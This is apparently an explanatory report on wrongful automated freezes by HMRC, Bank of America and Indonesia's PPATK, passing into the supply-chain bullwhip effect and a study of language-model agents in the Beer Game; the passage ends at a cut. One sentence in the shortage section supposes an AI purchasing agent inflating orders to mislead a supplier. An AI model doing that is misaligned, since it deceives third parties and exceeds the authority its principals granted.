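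Besides lacking a senior owner, HMRC had no internal forum responsible for approving the move from trial to full operation. An outside body, the Debt and Fraud Information Sharing Review Board, considered the trial results and recommended a wider launch. The board is a group of officials and outside experts that reviews data sharing between departments. HMRC submitted its proposal to the board in June 2025, a month after the workshop, without mentioning the planned changes. It regarded them as internal matters outside the board's remit, which covered data sharing but not how the department handled enquiries.

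So the board relied on results from a process that HMRC had already decided to replace. Each party could say it had kept to its role, and nobody with the authority to stop the launch had seen the design that HMRC was about to use. The board told the auditors it would expect to hear about major changes between a trial and a launch, and it now asks departments to declare them every year. The National Audit Office recommends that HMRC reassess the risks whenever it cannot staff a process as planned.

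### 23,794 suspended payments

HMRC started slowly in August 2025, with about 2,000 enquiries in the first seven weeks. It then opened 1,438 in the week beginning 15 September and more in every following week until late October. Marks dates HMRC's first decisions on these cases to October. The slow start therefore gave HMRC little protection, because it had multiplied the number of suspensions before it knew how many of the first 2,000 had targeted the right people.

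Simon Pilbrow spent five days in Vienna with his family in 2023, flying both ways through Heathrow. Two years later HMRC stopped his child benefit because it had no record of his return, he told The Detail (*HMRC U-turn after families wrongly stripped of Child Benefit*). The trial would probably have spared him because its search did not go back that far, and a payroll check should also have shown that he worked at Tesco. Eve Craven lost her benefit about 18 months after a five-day trip to New York, according to the BBC's *HMRC to review suspending 23,500 child benefit payments*.

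Someone who knew the travel routes could have predicted many of the errors. The Home Office matched only flights, so a family that flew out and came back by ferry or through the Channel Tunnel appeared to have stayed abroad. In Northern Ireland many people fly home through Dublin, where flights are cheaper and more frequent, and cross the land border by bus or car without a passport check. The Detail describes a Belfast mother who flew to Italy in May 2025 and returned through Dublin. HMRC stopped her payments and asked her for three months of bank statements, hospital records and a letter from her child's school.

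HMRC suspended payments to 826 Northern Irish claimants, 744 of whom were eligible, according to Marks. The flag was right in 10% of cases in Northern Ireland and about 40% elsewhere. At 10%, a freeze would not be justified even using the £500 and £100 figures from the bank example.

*HMRC reinstates 17,000 frozen Child Benefit cases after checks error* (Dunton, 2026) reports that Jonathan Athow, an HMRC director general, told MPs the trial had probably covered only 140 Northern Irish cases, perhaps too few to reveal the problem. This explanation is hard to accept if the error rate was similar during the trial. If nine in ten of those 140 people had been eligible, compared with fewer than half of the matches overall, anyone who listed the results by region would easily have seen the gap. The payroll check may have hidden it by clearing many of them before they had reason to complain.

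By HMRC's account, staff suspended each payment by hand. They followed guidance and could allow for circumstances such as a request for more time. But the redesign had removed the main independent evidence they could have used before stopping the money. A temporary worker with little more than a name and a travel record can confirm that the name is on the list, but adds much less protection than "manual decision" suggests. Around mid-October, HMRC recognised that something was wrong, and it opened more than a fifth of all the enquiries in the week that followed.

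### Why confirmed ineligible cases fell from 54% to 38%

The National Audit Office compared the trial and the launch on the same basis. Both sets of figures, which date from April 2026, include everyone the payroll check cleared.

| Outcome | 2024 trial | First full launch |
|---|---|---|
| Matches investigated | 4,183 | 23,794 |
| Confirmed ineligible | 2,245 (54%) | 9,010 (38%) |
| Confirmed eligible after an enquiry | 1,411 (34%) | 8,829 (37%) |
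| Cleared by the payroll check | 527 (13%) | 5,327 (22%) |
| Not yet settled | 0 | 628 (3%) |

Both columns include the people whom the payroll check cleared, so moving the check cannot alone explain the fall. But the move stopped payments to people whom HMRC could have cleared from its own records. In the trial, 527 families never noticed the check, whereas in the launch 5,327 families lost their payments until HMRC ran a simplified version of the check in October and November and automatically reinstated the payments.

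HMRC attributes the fall to a concession it made after the problems emerged, which let people confirm by telephone, without documents, that they lived in Britain. The auditors agree that this probably lowered the standard of proof. The simplified payroll check was also less strict than the original and tended to favour claimants. If looser checks explain the whole fall, some ineligible people kept their benefit and the 38% figure makes the match look worse than it was.

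The longer search period probably had the opposite effect by adding old trips and misrecorded flights to the list. The payroll check could have cleared a larger share of people either because it was laxer or because the list contained more people who had been wrongly flagged. HMRC changed too much at once for anyone to separate the two effects using the totals.

There is also some doubt about the word "ineligible". HMRC ended payments to people who did not answer its letters, so claimants could be classed as ineligible for not replying. About 5,600 enquiries were still open in January 2026. Dunton reports that Marks told MPs these claimants had not responded and that HMRC deemed them to have left the country. Not replying is reasonable evidence of emigration, because people who have moved abroad are unlikely to answer letters sent to their old UK address, but parents who moved within the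 UK or gave up on the 14-page letter may not reply either. The number of ineligible cases fell from 9,600 in March to 9,300 in July, in figures that included the results of claimants' requests for reconsideration.

### Almost three-quarters, or 59%

At the same January hearing, Marks said payments had resumed for 17,048 of the 23,794 claimants (72%) by the end of December. By April, the National Audit Office counted only 14,156 (59%) as eligible or cleared. Families were still getting their money back between December and April, so the total should have risen.

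The likely explanation is a counting error. HMRC corrected its figures in a letter of 13 March, which Beyond the Vote's *Correspondence from HMRC on update on Child Benefit compliance exercise* (2026) summarises. The earlier counts had included people HMRC had assessed at the outset but never opened an enquiry into. The revised number of people confirmed eligible by the end of December is about 12,800. For the end of November, the revised number is about 10,800, down from the 14,994 given in Tomlinson's *Child Benefit* (2025). The National Audit Office does not reconcile the two percentages, so this explanation relies on HMRC's account.

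The wrong figures were hard to spot because the January counts of resumed, ineligible and open cases added up to the right total. The resumed count included too many people, and the open count left out the same number of real cases.

Even correct figures would have been misleading in January. According to Marks's revised table, HMRC had found only 8% of closed cases ineligible by the end of December, but 41% two months later. Eligible parents want their money back and respond quickly, while a case against someone who has left the country may stay open until HMRC gives up waiting. An institution that judges its fraud flags by the first cases it closes will therefore think they are less accurate than they are. If it counts everyone who has not replied as a fraud, it will think they are more accurate than they are.

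### The repair

HMRC changed the process within two to four weeks of recognising the problem. At the end of October it stopped opening enquiries and taught the temporary staff to do the simplified payroll check, which suggests they could have done some version of it from the start. It also set up a dedicated telephone team, apologised and gave people four more weeks to send evidence. Of the enquiries into people it eventually found eligible, it had completed 76% by mid-November and 93% by the end of December. It could not tell the auditors how long the average family had gone without money.

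Since the second launch, in March 2026, HMRC has done the payroll check before suspending payments instead of after, and it suspends them only if the claimant does not reply within a month. The claimant then has another month before HMRC decides whether to end the benefit. Claimants now need to provide two documents instead of four, and they do not need letters from schools or doctors. HMRC sends the long form only as a follow-up, to people who may have rights under the withdrawal agreement.

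HMRC also changed who is on the list. The Home Office now searches ferry and Channel Tunnel records as well as flights. HMRC removes Northern Irish claimants who travelled to Ireland and cases where the child was born after the absence. These exclusions deal with the errors people reported in 2025 but would not catch a new kind of error. The payroll check does not cover parents who are self-employed or out of work.

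HMRC staged the rollout by capping new enquiries at 50 a week and raising the cap to 100 in the second half of April, while a separate team checked how every case was handled. By 27 July it had opened almost 4,100 enquiries. At 100 a week it would have opened fewer than 2,000, so the pace must have risen sharply when the trial period ended. It had closed only about 650 of these cases, and almost half of those claimants were ineligible. HMRC is again opening cases much faster than it learns how they end, although a falsely matched family now faces paperwork first and loses money only if it does not reply.

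### What the exercise saved

HMRC has a strong case that it was right to look for ineligible claims. It estimates that the first launch saved £60 million gross, and it expects the whole programme to return about £14 for every £1 spent, while the Treasury and the Cabinet Office usually ask for at least £3. The savings were less than half the first-year target of £128 million from 20,475 ineligible claims, partly because HMRC stopped opening enquiries at the end of October.

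The £60 million estimate works out to roughly £6,450 for each of the about 9,300 ineligible claimants. That is more than four years of payments for one child, or nearly three years for two, so the estimate depends heavily on how long each wrong payment would otherwise have continued. If the estimate is right and 39% of the flags were correct, the exercise did more good than harm unless a wrongful suspension cost the average eligible family more than about £4,100 (6,450 × 0.39/0.61). Few families are likely to have lost that much.

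Immediate suspension is much harder to defend, because a month's warning would have kept nearly all of those savings. At the first launch's success rate, suspending payments immediately was worthwhile only if it did the average eligible family less than about £69 of harm. Gareth Davies, the head of the National Audit Office, concluded in its *HMRC must apply lessons from innovative attempts to reduce child benefit fraud* that HMRC had not struck the right balance between finding fraud and managing the effect on claimants, but should keep trying new methods.

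HMRC now expects to save less than the £350 million over five years the government announced in 2024. Marks told the Treasury Committee in September 2026 that HMRC is considering a longer search period to make up some of the difference. This time the extension would be deliberate, with safeguards against opening enquiries into absences from before the benefit began.

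## How a wrongful freeze is noticed and undone

HMRC corrected its mistake within months because it still held the payroll records that cleared people. In most wrongful freezes, the customer has to do more of the work. She must find out that her money is frozen, learn why so that she knows which document would prove the institution wrong, and reach someone with the power to lift the freeze. Lifting it returns only her own money, so she also needs compensation for late fees or missed rent.

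All of this went wrong during the Covid-19 pandemic at Bank of America, which had contracts with 12 US states to pay unemployment benefits onto prepaid debit cards. The fullest account is the *Consent Order* (2022), the bank's settlement with the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the US regulator for consumer finance. The bank neither admitted nor denied the findings. Software both rejected the customer's claim and triggered the freeze, using a few fixed rules and no AI agent.

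### A filter that rejected reports of theft

When a cardholder reports a withdrawal she didn't make, US law requires the bank to investigate. Until September 2020, Bank of America's staff might compare the place of the withdrawal with her home address, look at footage from the cash machine or contact her. Reports of theft surged that summer, and on 28 September the bank introduced an automated filter that rejected a report without further investigation and froze the account if the report met any one of three fraud indicators. A cardholder who had just been robbed could lose access to any money the thief had left. She also stopped receiving benefit payments, because the bank did not accept deposits into a frozen account.

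One indicator covered withdrawals made with a PIN that the cardholder said someone else had obtained. According to the US District Court for the Southern District of California's *Order Granting Class Plaintiffs’ Motion for Class Certification* (2025), any report of an unauthorised cash-machine withdrawal triggered it. The indicator could not distinguish honest cardholders from dishonest ones, so its precision was the share of these reports that were false. Many of the reports were probably true, since California's cards had only a magnetic stripe, which is easier to copy than a chip. The bank had used chips on its other debit cards since 2014.

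The bank knew the filter could not replace an investigation. In an internal presentation that September, it acknowledged that establishing fraud would "require a detailed review of specific accounts, which given the volume, is unmanageable". The filter only postponed those reviews until after the freeze, when honest customers were already without money.

The CFPB counted about 188,000 reports nationwide that the bank wrongly rejected based on the filter's result alone. The settlement lets the bank refuse redress to anyone a state later finds ineligible, so a few of these reports may have been dishonest. The settlement doesn't give the total number of reports the filter flagged, so the filter's overall precision is unknown.

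### Letters that left out the freeze

For more than five months, the bank's rejection letters to Californians didn't mention that it had also frozen their accounts. From December 2020, it sent a second letter about the freeze several days after it happened, though some people never received one. Lindsay McClure found out about her freeze on 20 December, when her card was declined at a drive-through. The bank's letter about it was dated 1 February.

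The bank sent template rejection letters whose only stated reason was suspected fraud in either the account or the report of theft. McClure had been 127 miles from the cash machine at the time of the withdrawal, and she had told the bank so. She could not tell from the letter whether the bank doubted her story or her identity, and she would have needed different documents to prove each. Roland Oosthuizen asked the bank for its investigation findings and got no reply. The bank may have had none to send, because the filter had replaced the investigation.

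Bank of America could have told people that their accounts were frozen and how to get them reopened without describing its fraud indicators. Banks have a reason to be vague about those indicators, because fraudsters who learn the rule can work out how to avoid it.

Public agencies write uninformative letters too. Legal Aid at Work's *Major Settlement to Improve EDD’s Broken Notification System for Unemployment Benefits* describes a lawsuit over notices that did not make clear why California's Employment Development Department (EDD) had denied claimants benefits. Bank of America also sent people whose accounts it had frozen to EDD.

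### Nobody who could lift the freeze

Californians had to report a theft by phone, not online or at a branch. The claims department had fewer than 300 agents for the whole country until the end of September 2020. Callers waited nearly two hours on average between May and July, and more than an hour between September and December. Azuri Moon spent about 11 hours on the phone over four days in October before he got through.

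Reaching the bank didn't help people with frozen accounts, because the bank believed the state was better placed to check their identity and generally required them to prove it to EDD. In July 2020 EDD had about 1,400 staff for an average of 6.7 million calls a week, or nearly 4,800 per employee, and in August it was answering and resolving only 1% of calls. If every call had a 1% chance of success, a person would have to call 69 times to have an even chance of getting help.

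Bank of America had met EDD dozens of times that summer but did not tell the agency it was about to start using the filter and freezing accounts. Some of its agents then wrongly told callers that EDD had ordered the freeze. The CFPB said in *Federal Regulators Fine Bank of America $225 Million Over Botched Disbursement* that the bank should have known it was sending people into a "black hole".

The bank maintained that California was responsible for deciding eligibility and checking the identity of people with frozen accounts, according to Vixio's *Bank Of America Fined $225m For Bad Fraud Detection During Pandemic* (2022). The state did decide eligibility, but it had not asked for these freezes, and the bank could lift them without the state's help. People had to keep calling the state's Employment Development Department unless their hardship complaints reached the bank's executives through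 a politician, a lawyer, a legal aid group or the media.

### Late freezes and cancelled refunds

From 4 October to 2 December 2020, the filter kept rejecting reports of theft, but the bank unintentionally left the flagged accounts open. When the bank discovered this, it froze the accounts all at once on about 17 December, except those of people who had a request for reconsideration pending or whose rejection it had already reversed.

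The December freeze is hard to justify as an emergency measure. Moon reported the theft of $1,800 on 23 October, but the bank left his account open for 55 days and then froze it without warning a week before Christmas. A fraudster could have emptied the account in that time, and the bank had ample time to write to Moon. The freeze could still stop future benefits from reaching an impostor, but Moon's benefits came every two weeks, which left time for at least a short warning.

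The bank also ran the filter on old cases and took back the refunds on more than 11,000 reports that it had investigated and accepted. Kuang Ting Chong reported a $1,000 theft in July, and on 2 September the bank wrote to tell him that his refund was permanent. It froze his account on 28 September, reopened it on 4 October and took back the $1,000 the same day, leaving him with a negative balance. The bank then used his new benefits to pay down the debt, so he still couldn't get them after the freeze ended. In cases like his, staff had looked at the evidence, and the bank overturned their conclusions using a rule that was based on much less of it. Until at least December 2021, the bank corrected these reversals only for people who asked.

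### A block the bank could lift itself

On 18 March 2021 the bank stopped freezing accounts based on the filter's result and began blocking them instead. A blocked card didn't work either, but the bank could now check the customer's identity and lift the block itself. The filter kept rejecting reports of theft until 8 June.

The change did not immediately help people whose accounts were already frozen. The court's order describes what happened to nine cardholders, including these four:

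| Cardholder | Amount stolen | Days from report to refund | Days frozen | Further days blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candace Koole | $8,760 | 96 | 77 | 18 |
| Lindsay McClure | $1,003 | 57 | 55 | none |
| Azuri Moon | $1,800 | 164 | 91 | 28 |
| Vanessa Rivera | $800 | 140 | 41 | 33 |

Almost half of the time Rivera spent without access came after the bank changed the label from "frozen" to "blocked", so a count that stopped at that change would have missed it. McClure got her refund two weeks before the bank unfroze her account, so at first she couldn't spend it. The nine people represent a large group in a class action lawsuit, and their waits may not be typical.

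Suing often seems to have worked better than calling. McClure and Oosthuizen sued on 26 January 2021, and the bank dated their refund letters 27 January. Koole and Moon got their money within five days of filing a joint complaint on 1 April. Alex Yuan called repeatedly and got $1,800 back 60 days after he reported the theft.

In June 2021, federal judge Vince Chhabria issued an injunction sought by 15 jobless Californians. The Los Angeles Times (2021) reported that the bank negotiated the injunction's terms so that it would not have to unfreeze thousands of cards linked to claims already found to be fraudulent.

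The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Preliminary Injunction* (2021) is detailed enough to serve as a model for a working appeal. The bank had to reopen the reports it had rejected on the filter's result alone, but could spread them over 30 days to avoid a new rush. It had to write to people with blocked accounts, explaining why they were blocked and how to end the block. They could prove their identity at a branch or on a 24-hour phone line, where the bank had to keep the average wait for an answer to five minutes or less, 90% of the time. The bank had 45 days to settle a reopened report, and if it needed more than 10 business days, it had to advance the disputed money. It also had to tell people with blocked cards that they could ask EDD for a paper cheque, so that their next benefits could reach them during the dispute.

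### The bank's defence and the redress

Bank of America told Vixio that the expansion of unemployment benefits had led to unprecedented criminal activity, and there is a lot of evidence for this. The bank referred more than 640,000 suspicious accounts to California. These referrals helped uncover benefits issued to infants and 76,000 cards sent to states that don't border California. The state's auditor estimated that fraudulent claims had reached nearly $10.4 billion by January 2021. The CFPB itself acknowledged that many criminals who had obtained benefits also filed false reports of theft to get more. If the bank had refunded every reported theft without question, it would have paid these criminals twice.

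This is a good argument for using a filter to decide which reports need a closer look. It doesn't explain why the bank's letters didn't mention the freeze, or why the bank referred people to an agency that could not answer the phone. The settlement allows the bank to use a filter but forbids it from rejecting a report or freezing an account solely because of the filter's result.

In July 2022 the CFPB fined the bank $100 million, and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, fined it another $125 million. The bank also had to refund people whose reports it had wrongly rejected and pay each affected person a lump sum for the time without access. People did not have to come forward to receive the lump sum, as they did for HMRC's compensation. Anyone with evidence of a larger loss could apply for more through an independent administrator.

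The CFPB estimated that redress would come to hundreds of millions of dollars, but it is unclear how much the bank has paid. The US District Court for the Southern District of California blacked out the terms of the redress plan in its order, which records that the review was still going on in October 2024. American Banker's *BofA seeks to dismiss COVID-era unemployment fraud claims* reports that the bank told the court in March 2026 that everyone in the class action had been "fully compensated for their claim amounts", but it gives no total. A claim amount is the money a thief took, and does not include a late fee or the cost of losing a home while the account was frozen.

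Almost six years after the bank switched the filter on, its customers are still in court. *BofA Says Fraud Findings Doom Calif. Benefit Card Classes* (Perera, 2026) reported that the bank asked the judge in June 2026 to break up the classes, citing new evidence of benefits fraud. In August the judge, Gonzalo Curiel, sent the claims of more than 100,000 Californians to trial, according to Daily Journal's *Bank of America to face trial over California EDD debit card fraud* (2026). The customers want punitive damages and three times their actual losses. *Federal District Court Denies Bank of America’s Summary Judgment Motion* (2026), an account by Altshuler Berzon, one of the law firms representing them, quotes the judge as finding a genuine dispute over whether the bank had acted with malice or oppression, which a trial would have to settle.

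### How a backlog grows

Bank of America's customers waited for months partly because the bank could freeze accounts much faster than anyone could review them. Even a small mismatch makes waits grow. Suppose a bank freezes 2,000 accounts a day and its staff can review 1,500, in the order they were frozen. The backlog grows by 500 a day, so after 30 days 15,000 people are waiting, and the last of them will wait ten days (15,000/1,500). After 90 days the backlog is 45,000 and the wait is 30 days.

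If the bank freezes *a* accounts and reviews *r* a day, a person whose account it freezes on day *t* waits about (*a* − *r*)*t*/*r* days. The average wait over the first month is five days, half the wait for people whose accounts are frozen at the end of the month, so a manager who looks at monthly averages will notice the problem late.

Hiring more reviewers clears the backlog slowly. If the bank raises its capacity to 2,100 reviews a day after the first month, the backlog shrinks by 100 a day and takes 150 days to clear. If the bank stops freezing accounts instead, the original staff can clear it in ten days. HMRC took a similar step when it stopped opening enquiries at the end of October 2025.

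In real backlogs, people who can't get through call again, so the number of calls can grow much faster than the number of cases. Others never join the queue because they don't know about the freeze or have given up, which makes the backlog look shorter than it is.

### Why a long freeze needs stronger evidence

The harm to an honest customer, *C* in the threshold *C*/(*C* + *L*), grows with every day she waits. If each day costs her £10 and the freeze would prevent a £500 loss (*L*), the required probability of fraud rises like this:

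| Length of freeze | Harm to an honest customer | Probability of fraud needed |
|---|---|---|
| 3 days | £30 | 6% |
| 10 days | £100 | 17% |
| 30 days | £300 | 38% |
| 91 days | £910 | 65% |

The last row is as long as Moon's freeze, though the £10 a day is only an assumption.

A backlog can therefore make a useful filter harmful even if neither the filter nor the amount of fraud changes. When 8% of a bank's flags are right, a freeze is worthwhile only if it lasts about four days or less. In the example of 2,000 freezes and 1,500 reviews a day, the wait exceeds four days before the end of the second week. The bank should then freeze fewer accounts, for instance by acting only on higher scores, until its reviewers catch up.

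Harm rarely grows by the same amount every day. A customer with some savings may get through the first two weeks with little harm and then miss her rent. If the missed rent costs her an extra £600 on day 20, the required probability rises from 28% on day 19 to 62% on day 20. Some of Bank of America's customers were charged late fees and missed phone and utility bills, and others faced eviction or the repossession of a car.

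The loss a freeze prevents can also grow over time, which is the best argument for a long freeze. If an impostor receives benefits every two weeks, each payment the freeze stops adds to the saving. If a freeze prevents £500 of fraud at the start and another £10 every day after that, the probability of fraud needed to justify a 30-day freeze falls from 38% to 27%. This rarely applies to ordinary card theft, because a new card and PIN would stop the thief as well as leaving the cardholder without money for another month would.

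### Millions of dormant accounts in Indonesia

In May 2025 Indonesia's financial intelligence agency, PPATK, announced that it had frozen dormant bank accounts, which nobody had used for a long time. Indra (2025) reported that customers had found their accounts blocked without notice, and that the agency then said it wanted to protect the public from online gambling and fraud. Inactivity may make an account attractive to criminals, but it is hardly evidence against the account's owner.

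Even the number of accounts is uncertain. SSEK's *Indonesia* (2025), a law firm update, puts it at about 31 million, and The Jakarta Post (2025) gives the same figure for the accounts that PPATK later reopened at 105 banks. Hamdhi's *Indonesia unfreezes 122 million dormant accounts* (2025) also counts 105 banks but almost four times as many accounts. The smaller figure may cover only the first announcement, but The Jakarta Post was still using it in August.

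After a public outcry, a PPATK spokesman said on 31 July that the accounts were open again but did not explain the decision (Estherina, 2025, *PPATK reopens blocked dormant accounts after backlash*). On 5 August the agency's head, Ivan Yustiavandana, said it had finished its analysis and returned the accounts to the banks to release. Infobanknews' *PPATK Ends Blocking of 122 Million Dormant Accounts, Here’s the Explanation* (2025) adds that some remained blocked because of suspicious transactions. Four days later, more than 100 million accounts, about 90%, were back in service, according to VOI's *PPATK Completes Analysis Of 122 Million Dormant Accounts* (2025).

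Roughly one account in ten was still not working after officials announced that the freeze was over. Each bank followed its own procedure for reactivating accounts. Eleven weeks passed between PPATK's announcement in May and the handover to the banks, though some customers had lost access earlier.

Most owners probably lost very little, since most of the accounts had been inactive for five to 35 years. The Jakarta Post cites 9,487 formal complaints, or about three for every 10,000 accounts, using the lower count of accounts. But the small number of complaints is poor evidence that the freeze did little harm, because people who never use an account may discover the freeze only in an emergency. Banks could have protected the same accounts by leaving them open and asking for proof of identity the next time someone tried to move the money.

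### Releasing money before the review is finished

Institutions fixed wrongful freezes fastest when they didn't make each customer prove her case. HMRC used its own payroll records to reinstate thousands of families, and PPATK unblocked almost every account at once while keeping some suspicious ones blocked. Bank of America's customers had to prove their identity one by one. Even after the bank took over the checks in March 2021, Koole, Moon and Rivera waited another 18 to 33 days.

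Bulk release also unfreezes some fraudsters' funds. An institution can use the same threshold to decide whom to release, as long as it counts only future harm and losses. If the money a thief wanted has already gone, freezing an account for another month prevents little further loss, but an honest customer would still be without her money for that month. Suspicious cases can stay frozen if the suspicion rests on more than the original flag.

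Requiring Bank of America to advance the disputed money from the start could also have made it bear the cost of its own delays, because it would have had to do without the money until it finished its review. Advances attract fraud, and false reports of theft were part of the reason for the filter. The injunction therefore made customers prove their identity before the bank had to advance anything. An identity check stops impostors but can't catch a cardholder who withdrew the cash herself and then reported it stolen, so the bank still had to look at footage from the cash machine in those cases.

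## How automated orders and rerouted shipments disrupt a supply chain

A bank can lift a wrongful freeze by changing its own records, but a company that has ordered too much stock usually can't undo the order alone, because its suppliers may already have spent money on it. Suppose a retailer's software orders 5,000 heaters from a factory abroad instead of 500. On the first day the retailer can probably cancel by email. A week later the factory has bought motors and casings for 5,000 heaters, and after four weeks it has built them. Once the heaters are at sea, the retailer has to pay for stock it can't sell or persuade the factory to share the loss.

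The retailer may also learn of the mistake late. If delivery takes seven weeks and the software orders every week, it can place six more orders before the first one arrives. A report on warehouse stock wouldn't show the extra heaters until they arrived.

Software that ignores goods already on order can cause a similar glut even when all its data is correct. Suppose a shop is 100 heaters short of its target and deliveries take three weeks. The software orders 100 heaters in the first week, then another 100 in each of the next two weeks because the shelves are still 100 short. The shop receives 300 heaters when it needed only 100. If a manager had approved orders of up to 100 a week, every order would have been within the limit.

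### Why swings in orders grow along the chain

The factory can't tell whether a large order reflects more customers or a software error. If it treats the order as real demand, it buys more from its own suppliers, who may do the same. Researchers call this the bullwhip effect, in which swings in orders grow as they pass from the shop back to the factory.

Executives at Procter & Gamble coined the term "bullwhip effect" to describe orders for Pampers nappies, according to *The Bullwhip Effect* by Chen, Drezner and colleagues. Parents bought the nappies at a fairly constant rate, but retailers' orders to wholesalers fluctuated, and the wholesalers' orders to Procter & Gamble fluctuated even more.

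The textbook *Operations & Supply Chain Management* (2025) measures the effect with a ratio:

bullwhip ratio = variance of orders / variance of demand.

Variance is the average squared distance from the mean, so a ratio of 4 means that the swings in a company's orders are twice as large as those in its customers' demand. With a ratio of 1, the swings are the same size.

Chen, Drezner and colleagues (2000), in *Quantifying the Bullwhip Effect in a Simple Supply Chain*, calculated how much of the bullwhip effect a retailer can cause simply by updating its forecast. Their retailer forecasts daily demand as the average of the last *p* days. At the end of each day, it orders enough to bring its stock, including goods on order, up to *L* days' forecast demand. *L* is the number of days from the order date to the delivery date, so it is 2 for an order placed on Monday evening that arrives on Wednesday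 morning.

Each order replaces what customers have just bought and adds any change in the target. When a new day enters the average, the oldest day drops out, so the forecast changes by the difference between the two divided by *p*. The target changes by *L* times as much. The order is therefore

order = (1 + *L*/*p*) × newest day's demand − (*L*/*p*) × demand on the day that dropped out.

If demand on one day is independent of demand on another, the variance of the order is (1 + *L*/*p*)² + (*L*/*p*)² times the variance of demand. Multiplying this out gives the formula:

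bullwhip ratio ≥ 1 + 2*L*/*p* + 2*L*²/*p*².

With *L* = 2 and *p* = 5, the ratio is at least 1 + 0.8 + 0.32 = 2.12. The standard deviation of orders, which is the square root of their variance, is therefore at least about 46% larger than that of demand.

Suppose this retailer normally sells 100 heaters a day but sells 150 on one cold day. The extra 50 raise the five-day average by 10 and the target by 20, so the retailer orders 170. Five days later, the cold day drops out of the average and the retailer orders only 80. Although nobody made a mistake and the software did what its designers approved, a one-time increase of 50 in customer demand made the factory's orders rise to 70 above normal and later fall to 20 below it.

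The formula gives the exact ratio if the retailer keeps no safety stock. Otherwise it gives a minimum, because the retailer adjusts its safety stock according to how wrong its recent forecasts were. *The impact of stochastic lead times on the bullwhip effect* (2017) explains that estimating those errors from recent data adds further variation. The formula also assumes that the retailer can return excess stock for free, which few suppliers would allow, but Chen and colleagues report that dropping this assumption made little difference in simulations. Amplification is smaller if high demand tends to persist from one day to the next.

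The ratio grows quickly with delivery time because the formula includes the square of *L*. *Deepbullwhip* (2026) gives the example of semiconductor factories, which can take 12 weeks or more to deliver. For a company that orders chips weekly, *L* is the 12 weeks of delivery plus the one week between orders, or 13. If the company forecasts from the last five weeks, the ratio is at least 19.7.

A longer forecasting period reduces the amplification, but the retailer then takes longer to notice a lasting change in demand. With *L* = 2, averaging over 20 days instead of five lowers the minimum from 2.12 to 1.22. A retailer that kept its target fixed would pass on demand without amplifying it. So a company that replaces a slow forecast with software that reacts to every sale may make its orders less stable, even if it never runs out of heaters.

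### Evidence from companies and the problem of shortages

Real companies vary more than the formula suggests. *Information Transmission and the Bullwhip Effect* (2012) examined 4,689 US public companies between 1974 and 2008 and found that for about two thirds of them, purchases from suppliers fluctuated more than sales to customers. The amplification averaged 15.8% of the variability in demand, with a median of 6.7%. These companies relied on people and conventional planning systems, so the effect long predates AI agents.

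The 15.8% average is far below the 112% in the retailer example, perhaps because swings in different products cancel out in company totals. *Operations & Supply Chain Management* calls the effect almost inevitable for individual products and gives an example in which production orders varied 7.68 times as much as demand. A purchasing agent that orders one product at a time could therefore create swings that hardly appear in the company's accounts.

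Shortages give buyers a reason to order more than they need. Suppose a supplier has 600 heaters and its software divides them in proportion to what each customer orders. Two retailers that each need 500 would receive 300 apiece. If one of them orders 1,000 instead, it receives 400 and the other receives 200. If both order 1,000, they each receive 300 again, but the supplier sees orders for 2,000 heaters when customers want only 1,000. It may expand production just before both retailers cancel the excess.

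Chen and colleagues list this behaviour among the main causes of the bullwhip effect, along with batch orders and price promotions. An AI agent told to keep the shelves full might find the same tactic. The company using it would have authorised it to buy heaters but probably not to mislead the supplier about how many the company needs, and the supplier's software would have no way to tell.

### Language models in the Beer Game

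Business schools teach the bullwhip effect with the Beer Game, a simulation in which four players run a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory. Each week every player decides how much beer to order from the next company up the chain. Only the retailer sees what customers buy, and the players can't talk to one another. Orders and shipments take time to arrive. The players try to minimise the cost of the whole chain.

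In *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management*, Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2026) gave all four roles to AI agents. Each agent received its stock, its unfilled orders, the latest order from its customer and its own last order and delivery, then decided how many cases to order. Holding a case cost $0.50 a week, and failing to deliver one cost $1 a week. The researchers compared the agents with more than 100 students from 12 groups at Georgia Tech.

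In the best set-up, where the agents also knew the current week's customer demand and had a fixed budget, their average cost was 80% below the students'. *When Supply Chains Become Autonomous*, an earlier article by the same researchers, reported savings of up to 67% with Llama 4 Maverick. The newer paper's text names the best model as Qwen-3 4B, but its detailed results list Qwen2.5 3B Instruct, so it is not entirely clear which model achieved the 80%.

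Comparing the agents with the students' average cost makes them look better than comparing them with a typical student team. The students averaged $3,207 over 11 games of 20 weeks, but four expensive games raised that figure, and the median was only $1,735. GPT-5 mini, without any help, averaged $2,142, which is 33% below the students' mean, yet seven of the 11 student teams did better. The best set-up averaged $652, which is 62% below the students' median and less than the cost of even the best student game. The researchers left out one student game that cost $208,920 and would have raised the students' average enough to make every agent look good.

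Older models did much worse. Without help, GPT-4o mini's costs were about twice the students' mean, and Llama 3.3 70B's were nearly four times the mean. Long and colleagues also report that Microsoft's Phi-4 and DeepSeek-R1-0528 broke basic ordering rules in more than 25% of cases. The earlier article describes these failures as decisions that were not in the required format. Software can reject such orders, although the shelves may then run empty, but a correctly formatted order for ten times too much beer is harder to catch.

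Costs also varied widely between identical runs. In the 20-week game their standard deviation ranged from 13% of the mean for GPT-4o mini to 46% for Llama 4 Maverick. The steadiest model was therefore one of the worst, because it was expensive nearly every time. The same models were less predictable over 25 weeks, when three of them produced these results in 30 runs each:

| Model | Average cost | Most expensive run | Standard deviation as a share of the average |
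|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | $3,927 | $8,644 | 45% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | $4,026 | $8,912 | 52% |
| Qwen-3 4B | $1,585 | $2,847 | 26% |

If a manager put GPT-5 mini in charge of ordering after watching it play one average game, costs could more than double the next time, even with the same customers and instructions.

### Agent bullwhip and decision bullwhip

Long and colleagues call this instability agent bullwhip when it increases further up the supply chain or over time. The ordinary bullwhip ratio compares orders from different weeks of one game, while agent bullwhip compares orders from the same week across repeated games. If the factory's order in week 15 varies more from game to game than the retailer's does, the chain has amplified the agents' inconsistency.

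In 30 games with Qwen-3 4B, the retailer's orders in week 15 hardly differed from game to game. The wholesaler's differed more, and the distributor's and factory's differed most. Orders also became less consistent as each game went on. An agent that ordered slightly too much one week had different stock the next, which changed its next order and eventually the other agents' orders.

The retailer may have little reason to distrust its agent because its own orders look steady, even while the factory has to hire and lay off workers as demand appears to swing. If separate companies run the agents, the company that could most easily correct an early error may bear the smallest share of the cost.

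Some of the variation in ordinary supply chains comes from customers, so the researchers separated the two sources. For an order *q* and a sequence of customer demand *D*,

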